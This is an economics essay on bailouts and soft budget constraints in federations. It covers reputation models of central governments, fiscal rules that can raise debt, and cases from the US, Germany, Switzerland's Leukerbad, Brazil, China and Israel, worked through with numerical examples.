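1. The region adjusts, by cutting spending for instance, or it borrows more than it can sustain.
2. If it borrows, the central government quietly gives it extra money or refuses.
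3. After a refusal, a debt crisis approaches. The region adjusts late, at a higher cost, or it presses on.
4. If it presses on, the central government either rescues it openly or lets it default.

Rodden's resolute type would rather accept a default than pay at any stage. The irresolute type would rather pay than see a default, and would rather pay early than late. Both types like it best when the region adjusts by itself. That gives an irresolute government a reason to refuse early, because a worried region may then adjust. If regions took every early refusal as proof of resolve, every irresolute government would refuse early, so an early refusal can't be proof.

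A region that is moderately unsure whether the government will refuse a bailout borrows to test it, then adjusts its budget late. A last-minute rescue happens only when a government that lacks the resolve to refuse has bluffed and the region has called its bluff. A default without a rescue should happen only when the region wrongly expected a bailout. Many soft budgets will therefore lead to small extra grants and spending cuts that come two years late, without a default or a prominent rescue.

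Rodden looked for such delays in Germany, where richer states pay into a revenue-sharing system and poorer ones receive from it. He argued that the paying states had little hope of a bailout, while the receiving states had good reason to expect one because the constitution promises similar living conditions everywhere. Using data on the ten western states from 1974 to 1995, he compared how spending responded when revenue fell below its trend. Both groups borrowed at first to protect spending, but the effect was more than twice as large in the receiving states. By the second year, the paying states had restrained spending growth enough to offset nearly all of the initial effect, while the receiving states showed no sign of doing so.

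The results held when Rodden controlled for income and unemployment, but ten states are a small sample, and the poorer ones may have had fewer easy cuts to make. If his reading is right, one government can have several reputations at once, since the same federal ministry was believable in Stuttgart but not in Bremen.

### A federation in three years

In both models so far, a government keeps its reputation by doing nothing, but the rules of many federations also require it to penalise regions that borrow too much. Dovis and Kirpalani (2018), in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*, asked whether such rules help when nobody is sure that the centre will enforce them.

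The model federation lasts three years and has many regions, some of which may start slightly richer than others. Each region's government cares about its own residents' services, has its own tax revenue, and can borrow abroad at a fixed interest rate. The central government cares equally about all residents, but it has no revenue and can only move money between regions. A constitution forbids any such transfers. It may also contain a fiscal rule, which sets a cap on first-year debt and a penalty for exceeding it.

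A committed centre obeys the constitution, while an opportunist centre does whatever seems best each year. The regions share a belief about which type they have.

1. In the first year the regions decide how much to spend and borrow.
2. At the start of the second year the centre makes transfers or refrains, and enforces the penalty or lets it go.
3. The regions update their belief. If the centre has broken the constitution in any way, its reputation falls to zero. If it has obeyed, its reputation stays the same or rises, by the formula used for the town.
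4. The regions spend and borrow again.
5. In the third year an opportunist evens out spending across the regions, which amounts to sharing all their debts. A committed centre leaves each region to repay its own.

A region that borrows in the second year will bear the full cost only if the centre is committed to refusing bailouts, so regions borrow more when the centre's reputation for refusing is weaker.

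Without a fiscal rule, an opportunist gives up little by looking committed in the second year. If the regions are alike, they have the same debts, so there is nothing to even out. If one region has somewhat more debt, it borrows against the transfer it expects in the third year, so its services hardly suffer. The opportunist therefore makes no transfers, and nobody learns its type until the end.

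### How a debt rule can raise debt

If the centre has a poor reputation and caps borrowing below what the regions would otherwise have borrowed, they all break the cap. An opportunistic centre would then have to penalise every region to keep looking committed, which would hurt the residents it cares about. If it doesn't value the future highly enough, it waives the penalties, and the regions learn that it is an opportunist in the second year instead of the third.

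A region has less to fear from borrowing if it will learn early whether the centre is committed to refusing a rescue. Suppose a refusal would force the region to cut 6 from its services, and the pain equals the square of the cut. If the region finds out in the last year, it cuts 6 at once, for a pain of 36. If it finds out a year earlier, it can cut 3 in each of two years, for a total pain of 18. Because a refusal would hurt half as much, the region borrows more at the start.

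The effect can be very large. An extreme case of Dovis and Kirpalani's equations has a great many identical regions, each with revenue of 1 a year, no interest, and satisfaction that rises with the square root of spending. Suppose the centre's reputation and the penalty are both 0.1, and each region expects the others to break the cap. The best plan would be to spend 1 every year.

| | Spending in year 1 | Spending in year 2 | Spending in year 3 |
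|---|---|---|---|
| No debt rule | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.01 |
| Rule broken, penalty not enforced | 2.84 | 0.16 | almost 0 |
| Rule broken, penalty enforced | 2.84 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Debt at the end of the first year is 0.49 without the rule and 1.84 with it. No real region could borrow this much, since lenders would stop long before, but Dovis and Kirpalani also prove that such a rule raises debt when reputation is low.

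The result reverses when the centre's reputation is high. Each region then thinks it will probably have to pay the penalty, so it keeps its debt under the cap. Rules therefore work best in the model when the centre needs them least, because regions that expect no help borrow less anyway.

The town example shows the same reversal. Suppose a rule obliges the government to fine a failed town 1, and that taking the money from an insolvent town costs outsiders another 1.5 in unpaid bills. Refusal now costs the opportunist 3.5 more than a rescue and saves at most 3 next year, so the opportunist rescues the town in the first crisis. At a reputation of 0.5, the town would have made an effort in the first year without the rule. With the rule, it stands to lose 6 in a crisis instead of 5, but it expects a rescue half the time, so effort saves it only 0.9, less than the effort costs, and it makes none.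 At a reputation of 0.65, the rule helps after a quiet first year. Effort in the second year then saves the town 1.17 with the rule and 0.975 without it, so the town makes an effort only if the rule is in place.

The result depends on several assumptions. Penalty money vanishes in the model. If the centre instead collected the same penalty from every region and returned it in equal shares, enforcement would cost nothing and an opportunist could go on looking committed. The model also assumes that regions always repay their lenders and that lenders never raise the interest rate. The proofs cover only reputations close to 0 or 1. The outcome also depends on what regions expect each other to do. When there are very many regions and all the others obey, penalising one offender costs the centre almost nothing, so obedience can last even under a centre with a poor reputation, but when all of them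 disobey, enforcement is too expensive.

### Why weak governments announce strict rules

Dovis and Kirpalani add a first stage to their model in which the centre chooses whether to have a rule. They find that a centre with a low reputation will often choose to have one, even though rules backfire in the model when reputation is low.

A centre committed to refusing bailouts wants the regions to know it. It can show them by announcing a rule with a costly penalty and then enforcing it, which an opportunist would not do. The announcement alone does not change the centre's reputation, because an opportunist would also announce the rule to avoid giving itself away. Enforcement raises the committed centre's reputation from almost nothing to certainty, and the regions borrow sensibly from then on. The drawbacks are higher debt in the first year and the damage that the penalties do.

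This happens only for a middle range of discount factors. A very impatient committed type won't accept the loss needed to be recognised, and a very patient opportunist would enforce the rule. If the regions are identical, the range disappears. The committed type also can't just follow rules mechanically. Dovis and Kirpalani treat it as a government that chooses its promises freely but suffers a heavy loss if it breaks one.

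In an earlier draft that modelled two regions, Dovis and Kirpalani (2017) also found that binding rules make people worse off when the centre's reputation is low, and that a planner designing the constitution would then leave them out. The version published in the *American Economic Review*, Dovis and Kirpalani (2020), keeps the finding about debt.

The main historical case is the euro area. The Stability and Growth Pact limits members' deficits to 3% of GDP and their debts to 60%, with fines of up to 0.5% of GDP for repeated breaches. Germany and France broke it in 2003 and paid no fine. Greece, Ireland and Portugal later received rescues, after which the European Union tightened the rules, but Spain and Portugal soon broke the new ones without being fined. Similarly, Brazil's federal government took over the debts of 25 of the 27 states in 1997, worth about 13% of GDP, and then passed a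 strict Fiscal Responsibility Law.

The order of events fits the model, but the European case has another possible explanation. National ministers vote on one another's penalties, so the 2003 decision may have shown how many votes Germany and France could gather rather than what type of central authority Europe had. Dovis and Kirpalani leave voting on sanctions to later work. The euro rescues are also a problem for Rodden's 2004 view that the bailout problem gave little reason for the pact. He held that view because the union had hardly any tax revenue of its own and he doubted that lenders saw a guarantee, but the rescues came within seven years.

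Dovis and Kirpalani also compared European countries before and after changes in the rules that bind their regions and towns, using the World Bank's score for government effectiveness as a stand-in for reputation. Stricter rules tended to go with lower local deficits where the score was high, and with higher deficits where it was in the bottom 15%. They call this suggestive, which seems right, because a government can have a competent civil service without a record of refusing rescues, and it may tighten its rules because it can see local deficits rising.

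### American state debts, 1790 and the 1840s

The United States offers a longer test, because its federal government rescued the states once and then refused. Sargent (2011) interprets the two decisions in terms of reputation in *United States then, Europe now*, a draft of his Nobel lecture.

After the War of Independence, the central government and the states together owed about $79 million, some 40% of GDP, and $25 million of it was state debt. In August 1790 Congress accepted Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton's proposal to take over the states' debts. The new constitution had already moved the power to tax imports, the best source of revenue, from the states to the federal government. Hamilton wanted the states' creditors to depend on the federal government, so that they would support federal taxes. Investors had traded the old bonds at deep discounts, and these discounts disappeared.

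The justification for the takeover was that the states had borrowed most of the money to fight a common war. Sargent argues that lenders should have seen it as payment for that war only, but that some took it as a promise to take over future debts too.

Over the following decades the states borrowed for canals, railways and banks, and by 1841 they owed $198 million. In 1841 and 1842, eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying. Five of the nine repudiated all or part of their debts, denying that they owed the money. Congress debated a second takeover of state debts but refused. Supporters cited the 1790 takeover, and opponents answered that the new debts had paid for local projects.

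Refusing to bail out the states made it harder for the federal government to borrow. It had paid off its own debt a few years before, but when it tried to sell bonds in London in 1842, it found no buyers. According to PBS, the banker James de Rothschild told its agents that they could not borrow "a dollar, not a dollar". Sargent argues that the refusal damaged the government's standing with foreign lenders, who did not distinguish between federal and state promises, but gave it a reputation among the states for not paying their debts. During the 1840s more than half the states rewrote their constitutions to require balanced budgets. Only nine had defaulted, so some of these states had only seen others default without a bailout.

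In a short piece for the Hoover Institution, Sargent adds that a second rescue would probably have led the federal government to take more control of state taxes. The two-type model supports part of his reading. A refusal is most convincing when an opportunist would have agreed to the rescue, and Congress refused while federal credit was at its lowest. But many members of Congress came from states with little or no debt, whose taxpayers would have paid for the others. If they voted on that basis, the refusal is weaker evidence of how a later Congress would vote when different states were in debt.

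Historians also dispute whether hopes of rescue caused the borrowing. Wallis, Sylla and Grinath (2004), in *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation*, trace it mainly to a boom in land sales and values. More than half of the debt outstanding in 1841 dated from 1837 or later, although people often say the financial panic of 1837 ended the boom. The paper describes four ways in which states planned to pay, none of which involved the federal government. New York set aside taxes on salt and auctions from the start. Pennsylvania borrowed to pay its interest and hoped canal tolls would come in before it needed new taxes. Mississippi expected the banks it had invested in to service its bonds. The western states counted on property taxes from land that was rising in value.

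Pennsylvania looks most like a region testing a government's resolve, because it put off a tax it could have levied. Grinath, Wallis and Sylla (1997) report in *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure* that Pennsylvania and Maryland resumed payment, with back interest, once they had passed a property tax. The other defaulters already had high property taxes and could raise little more. So the refusal of a bailout may have pushed Pennsylvania and Maryland to levy a tax they had avoided, while most of the others probably lacked the means to pay. The evidence is thin even for those two states, because New York and Massachusetts brought back property taxes in the same years without having defaulted.

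The aftermath is also disputed. *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints* points out that many of the defaulting states returned to the credit markets fairly quickly and on good terms, so their reputations suffered for less time than the episode's fame suggests. Beach compared states that reformed their constitutions at different times and found that reform lowered borrowing costs only for those that had defaulted. This suggests that lenders valued the new legal limits where they had most reason for doubt, and that some of the later discipline came from the states' own laws rather than from Congress's refusal.

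A century and a half after Congress refused to bail out indebted states, rating agencies still judged American states on their own resources. Rodden found that in 1996 a state whose debt equalled its own yearly revenue could expect a rating of AA− from Standard & Poor's, while an Australian state with the same burden could expect AA+ or AAA. Canadian provinces were treated like American states, although Congress's refusal did not apply to them. Rodden argues that this is because both raise most of their own money, and a government with its own taxes is easier to refuse.

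### China's declared refusal

In 2014 China's State Council, the national cabinet, declared that local governments must repay what they borrow and that the central government would not rescue them. Many had borrowed heavily through companies set up for the purpose, since the law barred most of them from borrowing directly. Between 2015 and 2018 they exchanged about 12 trillion yuan of older debts for official provincial bonds, which carried lower interest. In November 2024 the national legislature approved a further 10 trillion yuan programme, spread over several years, to replace off-budget debts.

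The declaration alone should have changed few minds, because an opportunist government would have made it too. The effect of the swaps on expectations is less clear. A city that exchanges a debt of 100 at 7% for a bond at 3.5% saves 3.5 a year but still owes the 100, so its leaders bear most of the cost of having borrowed. Its old lenders charged 7% because they saw a risk, yet they get all their money back. They have more reason than the city to conclude that Beijing will not let anyone fail, and as in the town example, lenders who expect a rescue stop checking borrowers.

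Such a change of belief would most naturally show up in interest rates on the borrowing companies' bonds, but these are hard to interpret. A fall after a swap could mean that lenders expect more rescues, or only that lower interest payments have made the city safer to lend to. Rates just after the 2014 declaration would be better evidence of whether lenders believed it, but the finance ministry announced the first trillion yuan of swaps within about six months.

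## Laws and institutions that make refusal credible

China's central government gave up nothing by declaring that it would not rescue its local governments. A law, a court or an overseer can make refusal more credible than a declaration does, but only by changing what the government stands to lose in a crisis.

### What a device has to change

In the town example, the superior government pays 10 for a rescue because refusing would cost it 12. To make refusal credible, a law or institution must either raise the cost of a rescue above 12 or reduce outsiders' loss below 10. It must also leave the town with a loss of at least 3.33 in a crisis, because a town with less to lose makes no effort even if it is certain of refusal.

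| Device | Cost of a rescue | Outsiders' loss | Town's loss | Government's choice | Effort | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 5 | pays | no | 4.0 |
| Strong penalty for rescuing | 13 | 12 | 5 | refuses | yes | 2.7 |
| Weak penalty for rescuing | 11.5 | 12 | 5 | pays | no | 4.6 |
| Procedure that protects outsiders | 10 | 9 | 5 | refuses | yes | 2.4 |
| Procedure that protects outsiders and the town | 10 | 9 | 3 | refuses | no | 4.8 |

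Protecting people outside the council from the effects of a crisis does more good than making rescues expensive, because even careful towns have crises. A penalty for rescues that is too weak to prevent them is worse than none, since the government pays for both the penalty and the rescue. The worst result comes from a procedure that protects everyone, including the council that caused the crisis.

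A device that fails the test can still help a government that expects to deal with the town again. If the device reduces outsiders' loss only to 11, a government that considers just one year still bails out the town. But the critical discount factor, the minimum patience needed to sustain refusal, falls from 0.42 to 0.26.

### The village with 170 million francs of debt

Leukerbad is a spa village in Valais, one of Switzerland's 26 cantons, which are equivalent to states. In the 1980s and 1990s its council paid for thermal baths, a sports centre, a car park and much else, mostly through companies that it partly owned and lent money to. The municipality's debt rose from 13.6 million francs in 1985 to 170.1 million in 1998, according to the court record in *No state liability for Leukerbad municipal debt oversight* (2003), from Omnilex's legal database. The 1998 debt was about 97,000 francs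 for each of the village's 1,750 residents.

The canton's auditors reported in July 1993 that the municipality would need more than 100 years to repay its net debt, and called its position alarming. They warned again in August 1996. Neither warning had any immediate consequence, and the canton first restricted the council's spending in September 1998.

Lenders had expected the canton of Valais to pay if the village could not. A federal law of 1947 freed cantons from liability for municipal debts, but it let each canton set its own rules, and cantons also had a duty to supervise their municipalities. Four creditors sued Valais, arguing that it should have stepped in years earlier. On 3 July 2003 the Federal Court in Lausanne dismissed their claims. According to Omnilex's summary, the court held that the supervision rules exist to protect municipalities and their finances, and that any benefit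 to lenders is incidental. The village had sued the canton too, but lost because its own conduct had done far more than the canton's to cause the damage, according to Omnilex's *Municipality's damages claim against canton dismissed for own fault* (2003).

The court decided whether Valais was liable for the lenders' losses, but it did not forbid a rescue. All four creditors were outside Valais: a cooperative in Bern that issued bonds for municipalities, Basel's cantonal bank, and the towns of Rheinfelden and Oftringen. A cantonal government that answers to its own voters can disregard such losses unless a court makes it pay them. Suppose that lenders from other cantons bear 4 of the 12 that outsiders lose in the town example. If the canton is liable for that 4, refusing a rescue costs it 12 and it pays for one, but if it isn't liable, refusing costs it 8 and it refuses.

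Christian Melly, who worked for the canton, explains in *Local Government Indebtedness and Debt Management in Switzerland* that a new company then bought the village's debts of €151 million for 22% of their value. It would pay a further 11% by 2023 if it could sell the electricity network and a water source. The village had only €12.5 million of the €33.3 million it needed, so the company borrowed the rest and the canton guaranteed the loan.

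That guarantee was a small rescue that covered about 14% of the original debt and left the lenders with most of the loss. The residents also bore losses, as the village raised its taxes to the cantonal maximum and cut its spending. Its population fell by about a fifth. By the test, Valais refused, and the village's own loss stayed well above the level at which a council stops caring.

### What lenders made of the ruling

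If investors had feared that cantons would end up paying for their municipalities, the ruling should have made the cantons safer to lend to. *Sovereign Bond Market Reactions to Fiscal Rules and No-Bailout Clauses* (Feld, Kalb and colleagues, 2013) tested this using monthly data from 1981 to 2007 on 288 bonds issued by 18 cantons. It compared the bonds' spreads, the extra interest they paid over federal bonds, before and after the ruling on 3 July 2003. The comparison allowed for each canton's debt and deficit, the size of the bond issue, investors' general appetite for risk, and a steady trend over time.

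Spreads were about 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) lower after the ruling, which would save a canton borrowing a billion francs about 2.5 million a year. This estimated effect is very large, since the average spread over the whole period was only 23 basis points. The published version, *Sovereign Bond Market Reactions to No-Bailout Clauses and Fiscal Rules* (Feld, Kalb and colleagues, 2017), estimates the drop at about 26 basis points.

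Because the ruling applied to every canton on the same day, the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that made cantons look safer than the federal government from mid-2003 onwards. Spreads had already been falling since about 2000, and several cantons tightened their budget rules at about the same time. In 2005 the cantons also received about 14 billion francs from the national bank's sale of surplus gold. Feld and colleagues checked whether worsening federal finances explained the result, and the estimate fell only to between 20 and 22 basis points.

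A comparison between cantons avoids most of this problem. In theory, cantons whose municipalities ran larger deficits should have paid more to borrow before the ruling, and those deficits should have stopped mattering after it. Before the ruling, as predicted, an extra municipal deficit of 1% of GDP went with a spread about 6 basis points higher. Afterwards, the same deficit went with a spread about 10 basis points lower, which the theory does not predict, and the change is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The study supports the claim that investors took notice of Leukerbad, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the 25-basis-point estimate implies.

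Lenders also became stricter with municipalities. The cooperative in Bern, which had let small places borrow cheaply by pooling their bonds, began to charge weak ones an extra 0.125% to 0.25%, and in 2011 it decided to wind the scheme down. Fourteen cities issued new long-term bonds in the five years before the ruling, compared with six in the five years after. Feld and colleagues suspect that large cities suffered less than small municipalities because investors still think them too important to fail. The ruling itself concerned only a village. If the refusal is losing force, or never applied to cities, one would expect lenders to charge small municipalities more when their debts grow, but not Zurich or Lausanne.

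### Germany's duty of last resort

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled both for and against states seeking federal bailouts. After its 1992 ruling in favour of Bremen and Saarland, the federal government paid both states special grants from 1994 to 2004. Berlin, whose debt had reached €61 billion, then asked for the same treatment. *Report from Germany* (2007) recounts the city government's argument that its budget was in a comparable state. The court refused in October 2006 because it found that Berlin's distress was not severe enough. DW's *No Money for Berlin* (2006) reports that the judges thought the city could very probably solve its problems by itself.

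The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 19 October 2006* (2006) treats supplementary federal grants as the last of several steps in sharing revenue. Blankart and Ehmke (2016), in *Collective Decisions on Public Debt*, point out that under the ruling the other governments must still rescue a state that has exhausted every other means. Such a state has to give up whatever is not indispensable, but the court did not define the term, and Blankart and Ehmke ask whether it covers a museum's latest purchase or the underground railway.

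This affects state treasurers and lenders differently. A treasurer in Berlin knows that help will come late, after painful cuts, if it comes at all. Forum of Federations reports that Berlin's finance minister, Thilo Sarrazin, compared the city to shipwrecked people who wave at a passing steamship that does not stop, so they have to row. Lenders don't have to wait, because either Berlin repays them or it reaches the last resort and the others must pay. A study by Alexander Schulz and Guntram Wolff, cited by Feld and colleagues, found that the states' borrowing costs did not rise after the ruling as would be expected if lenders had believed a bailout would really be refused. As in the town example, lenders who expect a rescue stop rewarding careful borrowers.

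A court's refusal hardens a budget only if parliament doesn't pay afterwards, and parliament went on paying where the court would not have ordered it to. A constitutional amendment of 2009 gave five states a combined €800 million a year from 2011 to 2019 in return for reducing their deficits. Berlin received €80 million a year, which was small compared with its debt. Bremen and Saarland received €560 million of the annual total, and since 2020, nearly three decades after the court first supported their claims, the Basic Law has granted those two states another €800 million a year between them.

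Blankart and Klaiber (2006) similarly argue in *Subnational Government Organisation and Public Debt Crises* that courts can help stabilise a federation by making liability clear, but can't choose its system of government. When Berlin applied, Germany's states could borrow fairly freely and were partly responsible for one another, and no ruling on one state's application could end that combination. The 2009 amendment also introduced a debt brake, which has barred the states from most borrowing since 2020, but they remain partly responsible for one another.

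### Brazil's ban on refinancing

Brazil's rules against bailing out its states were, on paper, among the strictest anywhere. In 1997 the federal government took over the debts of 25 states, so the states owed the money to it instead of to banks and bondholders. The 1997 contracts let the treasury deduct missed payments from the tax revenue it passed on to the states. Article 35 of the Fiscal Responsibility Law of 2000 then forbade one level of government to lend to another, even by refinancing or postponing an old debt.

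The terms of the main contracts stayed in place until 2014. Congress has since eased them several times.

| Law | Relief for the states |
|---|---|
| Complementary Law 148 of 2014 | Interest above inflation cut from 6% or more to at most 4% |
| Complementary Law 156 of 2016 | Up to 20 more years to pay, with a temporary reduction in instalments |
| Complementary Law 159 of 2017 | Payments suspended for states in severe trouble that accept a recovery plan |
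| Complementary Law 212 of 2025 | Up to 30 years to pay, with interest of 0% to 2% above inflation |

The last of these laws created a programme called Propag, which states could join until the end of 2025. In return for the lower rates, they hand over assets, pay into a fund that all the states share, or spend part of the savings on services such as technical schools. A state that repays 100 over 30 years in equal instalments pays about 5.8 a year at a real interest rate of 4%, about 4.5 at 2%, and about 3.3 at 0%. If 4% was a fair rate, the old debt is now worth only 77 to the federal government at the 2% rate, or 58 at 0%, although part of the difference goes to the fund or the schools.

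The ban fails the test because Congress can make an exception to it as easily as it passed it. Each takes a complementary law, which needs an absolute majority in both houses. The ban therefore raises the cost of a rescue only by the effort of assembling that majority, and members of Congress who represent indebted states will often gladly vote for the exception. If that effort adds 1, a rescue costs 11, and the government still prefers it to losing 12.

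The federal government can also give way more easily because it is the creditor. A grant to a bankrupt state would appear in this year's budget, whereas a longer repayment period costs little now and lowers federal income for decades. The courts have also helped the states. From 2018, Supreme Court injunctions allowed Minas Gerais, one of the most indebted states, to stop paying the federal government while the dispute went on. By stopping the treasury from collecting, the injunctions made refusal harder, unlike the Swiss ruling that a canton owed nothing, which had made it easier.

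A single renegotiation in a deep recession would be weak evidence that the ban had failed, but a series of them is much stronger evidence, particularly when new terms arrive long before the previous ones expire. A state finance secretary who has seen four renegotiations has little reason to treat the current contract as final.

A bailout ban that only a constitutional amendment could lift would be harder to set aside, but it could still fail if most parties agreed to amend the constitution. Germany's aid to Bremen and Saarland came through constitutional amendments.

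### Insolvency without closing the clinic

A municipal insolvency procedure fixes in advance who gets paid and which services continue. It is meant to reduce the damage from a failure, which bans and court rulings leave unchanged. *Subnational Debt Insolvency and Market Development* (2022) reports that developing countries adopted borrowing limits after the local debt crises of the 1990s and then found that they also needed a procedure for governments that broke the limits.

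Suppose the 12 that outsiders lose in the town example consists of 4 for lenders, 3 for suppliers in other towns, 3 for neighbours who use the town's clinic and buses, and 2 for other municipalities, because nervous lenders charge them higher interest. Now a court stops lenders from seizing the town's income and lets it pay current suppliers first. The clinic and buses keep running, so the neighbours' loss falls to 0.5, and the suppliers' loss falls to 1. The lenders' loss rises to, say, 4.5, because others are now paid before them. The total falls to 8, and the superior government refuses a bailout.

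The clinic also serves the town's own residents, so protecting it reduces the town's loss. If 3 of the town's loss of 5 came from lost services and 2 from higher taxes, a procedure that saves most of the services might reduce the total to 3, and the council would stop making an effort. Raising taxes until they account for a loss of 3 brings the total back to 4, which is enough to restore the effort. A good procedure therefore protects services but lets taxes rise, and perhaps lets the councillors who ran up the debt lose their jobs. The OECD lists protecting essential services and deterring strategic default, meaning default by a government that could have paid, among the aims that such a framework may have to balance.

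A procedure must also allow debts to be reduced. Switzerland's 1947 law allows longer repayment and lower interest, but, as Blankart and Ehmke note, it does not allow a cut in the sum owed. In *Omnilex's municipal trustee may not decide disputed claims by disposition*, the Federal Court held that the trustee whom the cantonal court had placed over Leukerbad could not interfere with the creditors' rights. The village had to persuade its creditors, who had already rejected an offer of 20%. Holders of 97% of the debt accepted 22% about four and a half years later. The OECD prefers a legal framework to such talks partly because a few creditors can hold out for full payment while the others accept less.

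Chapter 9 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a city that cannot pay its debts to reduce them. The city files a petition, and an automatic stay stops creditors from suing it or seizing its money. The city proposes a plan, and creditors vote on it in groups. A group accepts if more than half of those voting, holding at least two-thirds of the debt, agree. The court can impose the plan on a group that objects if another group has accepted and the terms are fair. Nobody can liquidate the city, and the court has little power over its spending.

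American cities and districts had used municipal bankruptcy more than 600 times by 2016. Detroit, the largest case, filed in July 2013 with debts of about $18 billion and left bankruptcy in December 2014 with about $7 billion less. The city kept its buses and fire stations running throughout, and creditors bore most of the loss. Michigan did provide a rescue of $195 million, about 1% of the debt, in a deal that softened the pension cuts and saved the city's art collection.

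Detroit shows that a large city can default on its lenders without the state paying most of the bill. It is much weaker evidence that Chapter 9 makes other cities more careful, since a city's decline over several decades has many causes. Each state also decides whether its cities may file for bankruptcy. When Harrisburg's council tried in 2011, Pennsylvania had already passed a law to prevent it. The court dismissed the case, and the state appointed a receiver. A state that forbids bankruptcy has to handle a city's failure another way, and lenders may reasonably guess that it will spend some of its own money doing so.

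Before the 2012 bailout of its local governments, Hungary had a law that made insolvent localities solely responsible for their debts and gave each one a trustee and an emergency budget (Ben-Bassat, Dahan and Klor, 2016, *Is centralization a solution to the soft budget constraint problem?*). The state still paid when many local governments got into trouble at once. As argued earlier, a procedure that limits the damage from one bankruptcy does little to calm lenders when there are hundreds. An unused procedure is a warning sign. If towns regularly get into difficulty and receive special loans while the insolvency court has no cases, people won't expect a failing town to go through the court.

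### Several lenders and one unfinished project

A rescue may also become less likely if no single body can carry it out, as Dewatripont and Maskin argued about banks. In the earlier example, one bank has lent 1 to a poor project and will lend a second 1 because the finished project returns 1.5. Their argument depends on where that 1.5 comes from.

Suppose that a finished project is worth 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that the bank can raise the chance of success by monitoring the borrower. Raising that chance to *a* costs the bank 1.5*a*² in staff and attention. A bank that keeps the whole 3 monitors enough to make success certain, which costs 1.5 and leaves it with 1.5. That is more than the second loan of 1 needed to finish the project, so the bank makes the loan.

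Now suppose the first bank has no money left and a second bank must provide the next 1. The second bank can't see how closely the first is watching.

1. If it expects certain success, it asks for a repayment of 1. The first bank then keeps only 2 of the 3, and it watches only enough for a two-thirds chance.
2. Knowing that, the second bank asks for 1.5. The first bank keeps 1.5, and the chance falls to a half.
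3. The second bank asks for 2, the first keeps 1, and the chance falls to a third.
4. The second bank would now need the whole 3, and the first bank would have no reason to watch at all.

No repayment satisfies both banks, so the project stops. A borrower with a poor project foresees this and never applies. The first bank would still rather finish the project and refuses only because it lacks the money. Dewatripont and Maskin recognise that divided lenders may also turn down good projects that take a long time to pay off.

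A higher-level government rescues a town to avoid harm and earns no return, so only part of the argument carries over. Suppose that, of the 12 that outsiders lose, people in the town's state lose 8 and people elsewhere in the country lose 4. If the state and national governments must each pay half of the 10 that a rescue costs, the national government refuses because it would pay 5 to avoid a loss of 4. The state would then have to pay all 10 to avoid a loss of 8, so it refuses too. The town gets nothing, although a rescue would cost the two governments 2 less than outsiders lose without it.

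This protection disappears once the two governments bargain. If the state pays 7 and the national government pays 3, both are better off than if they refuse. Dividing the decision therefore works best when the governments find it hard to agree or to pay each other. A standing committee that splits the cost of each rescue by formula is a sign that the division is failing.

Another drawback of dividing the lenders is that nobody may check the borrower at the start. An article from the IEA (2015), a London research institute, reports that none of Leukerbad's creditors wanted to bear the cost of monitoring alone, so each left it to the others. Blankart and Ehmke argue that the 2003 ruling fixed this problem. Once lenders knew that they would bear the losses, they wanted information, and specialists at the University of St. Gallen and in the larger banks began to rate municipalities and cantons.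 Scattered lenders may therefore organise themselves to discipline a town, but they do little while they expect a rescue.

### Regions that compete for investors

In *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint* (1998), Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland found another way that dividing power can prevent rescues. In their model, a government can spend money either on failing state firms or on infrastructure that attracts private capital, which can move between regions.

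Suppose a government has 10 to spend. It can rescue a firm, which would avert a loss of 12, or build roads and power lines, which would be worth 9 to the country as a whole. A national government rescues the firm. But the roads and power lines are worth 14 to the region that builds them, because they attract a factory that would otherwise have gone to a neighboring region. A regional government with the same 10 therefore builds them and lets the firm close. Competition between regions discourages rescues by raising the value of what a region gives up to make them.

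Competition between regions causes another kind of waste. If every region builds roads to attract the same factories, the factories end up spread much as before, and each region has more roads and fewer schools than its residents would choose. Qian and Roland also consider who controls the money supply. If regions can obtain new money to support their firms, each region benefits from its own rescues while the whole country shares the inflation. Regional control of spending therefore needs to be combined with central control of money.

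Their argument concerns the budgets of firms. They caution that decentralisation doesn't necessarily harden the budgets of regional governments, and the model gives good reason to doubt that it will. A region that spends heavily to attract investors may run out of money, and the national government must then decide whether to bail it out. China's local governments, for example, competed hard for investment, borrowed heavily through special companies, and then needed help with their debts. A count of closed factories could therefore suggest that budgets were hardening while the soft budget constraint was moving from firms to regional governments.

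### Overseers and borrowing limits

A higher government may also restrict the council's choices instead of trying to influence them, most simply by limiting borrowing. Under the 1980 law, a municipality in Valais needed the canton's approval for loans above 10% of its previous year's income, and a loan without the required approval was invalid. Melly reports that Leukerbad did not submit its loans for approval, and the banks lent anyway.

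A limit reduces the harm from a failure only if someone enforces it. The canton's own files contained signs that nobody did, since the auditors had written in 1996 that the council was breaking the rules on loans. Limits can even make it harder to refuse a bailout, because creditors can argue that a government that supervises a town shares the blame. Leukerbad's creditors made that argument and lost. But according to Omnilex's summary, a canton can be liable if it neglects an essential duty, so a lender with a better case might win.

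A 2004 Valais law requires a municipality with a balance-sheet deficit to produce a recovery plan and lets the canton assign it an adviser. Melly credits the law with much of the improvement in municipal finances since then. He also reports that after Leukerbad, lenders charged Valais municipalities more and councils postponed investments, so his account does not separate the effect of supervision from that of warier lenders.

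Israel offers a better test. Its government repeatedly covered municipal deficits between 1989 and 1997. From 2004 it applied fixed rules to failing localities. It could appoint an accountant who had to approve every expense and who reported to the interior ministry. It could impose a recovery programme with targets for spending, staff and tax collection, and pay off part of the debt if the locality met them. It could also dismiss the mayor and council and install a board. By 2004, 115 of 193 localities were under some kind of intervention.

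Ben-Bassat and colleagues compared localities with and without intervention from 2000 to 2010. The two groups were very different at the start, so the most useful results come from 52 similar localities with short-term debts close to 17.5% of revenue, the level above which a recovery programme applied. The ministry had intervened in 27 of them in 2004 but not in the other 25.

Spending per resident fell by about 1.9% for each year of intervention, or more than 9% over the average five-year intervention, mostly because localities paid less in salaries. The intervention had no significant effect on deficits or debts. Besides being placed under control, these localities received much larger recovery payments from the ministry.

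When the study separated the kinds of intervention, all the gains in spending and tax collection came from the appointed accountants. Recovery programmes brought in money from the ministry but had no other measurable effect. Ben-Bassat and colleagues suggest that councils negotiated their programmes and could drift from the targets when nobody was watching the accounts. Another study of Israel, *Revenue Decentralization, Central Oversight and the Political Budget Cycle*, found that the accountants also ended the extra spending that municipalities otherwise undertook before elections.

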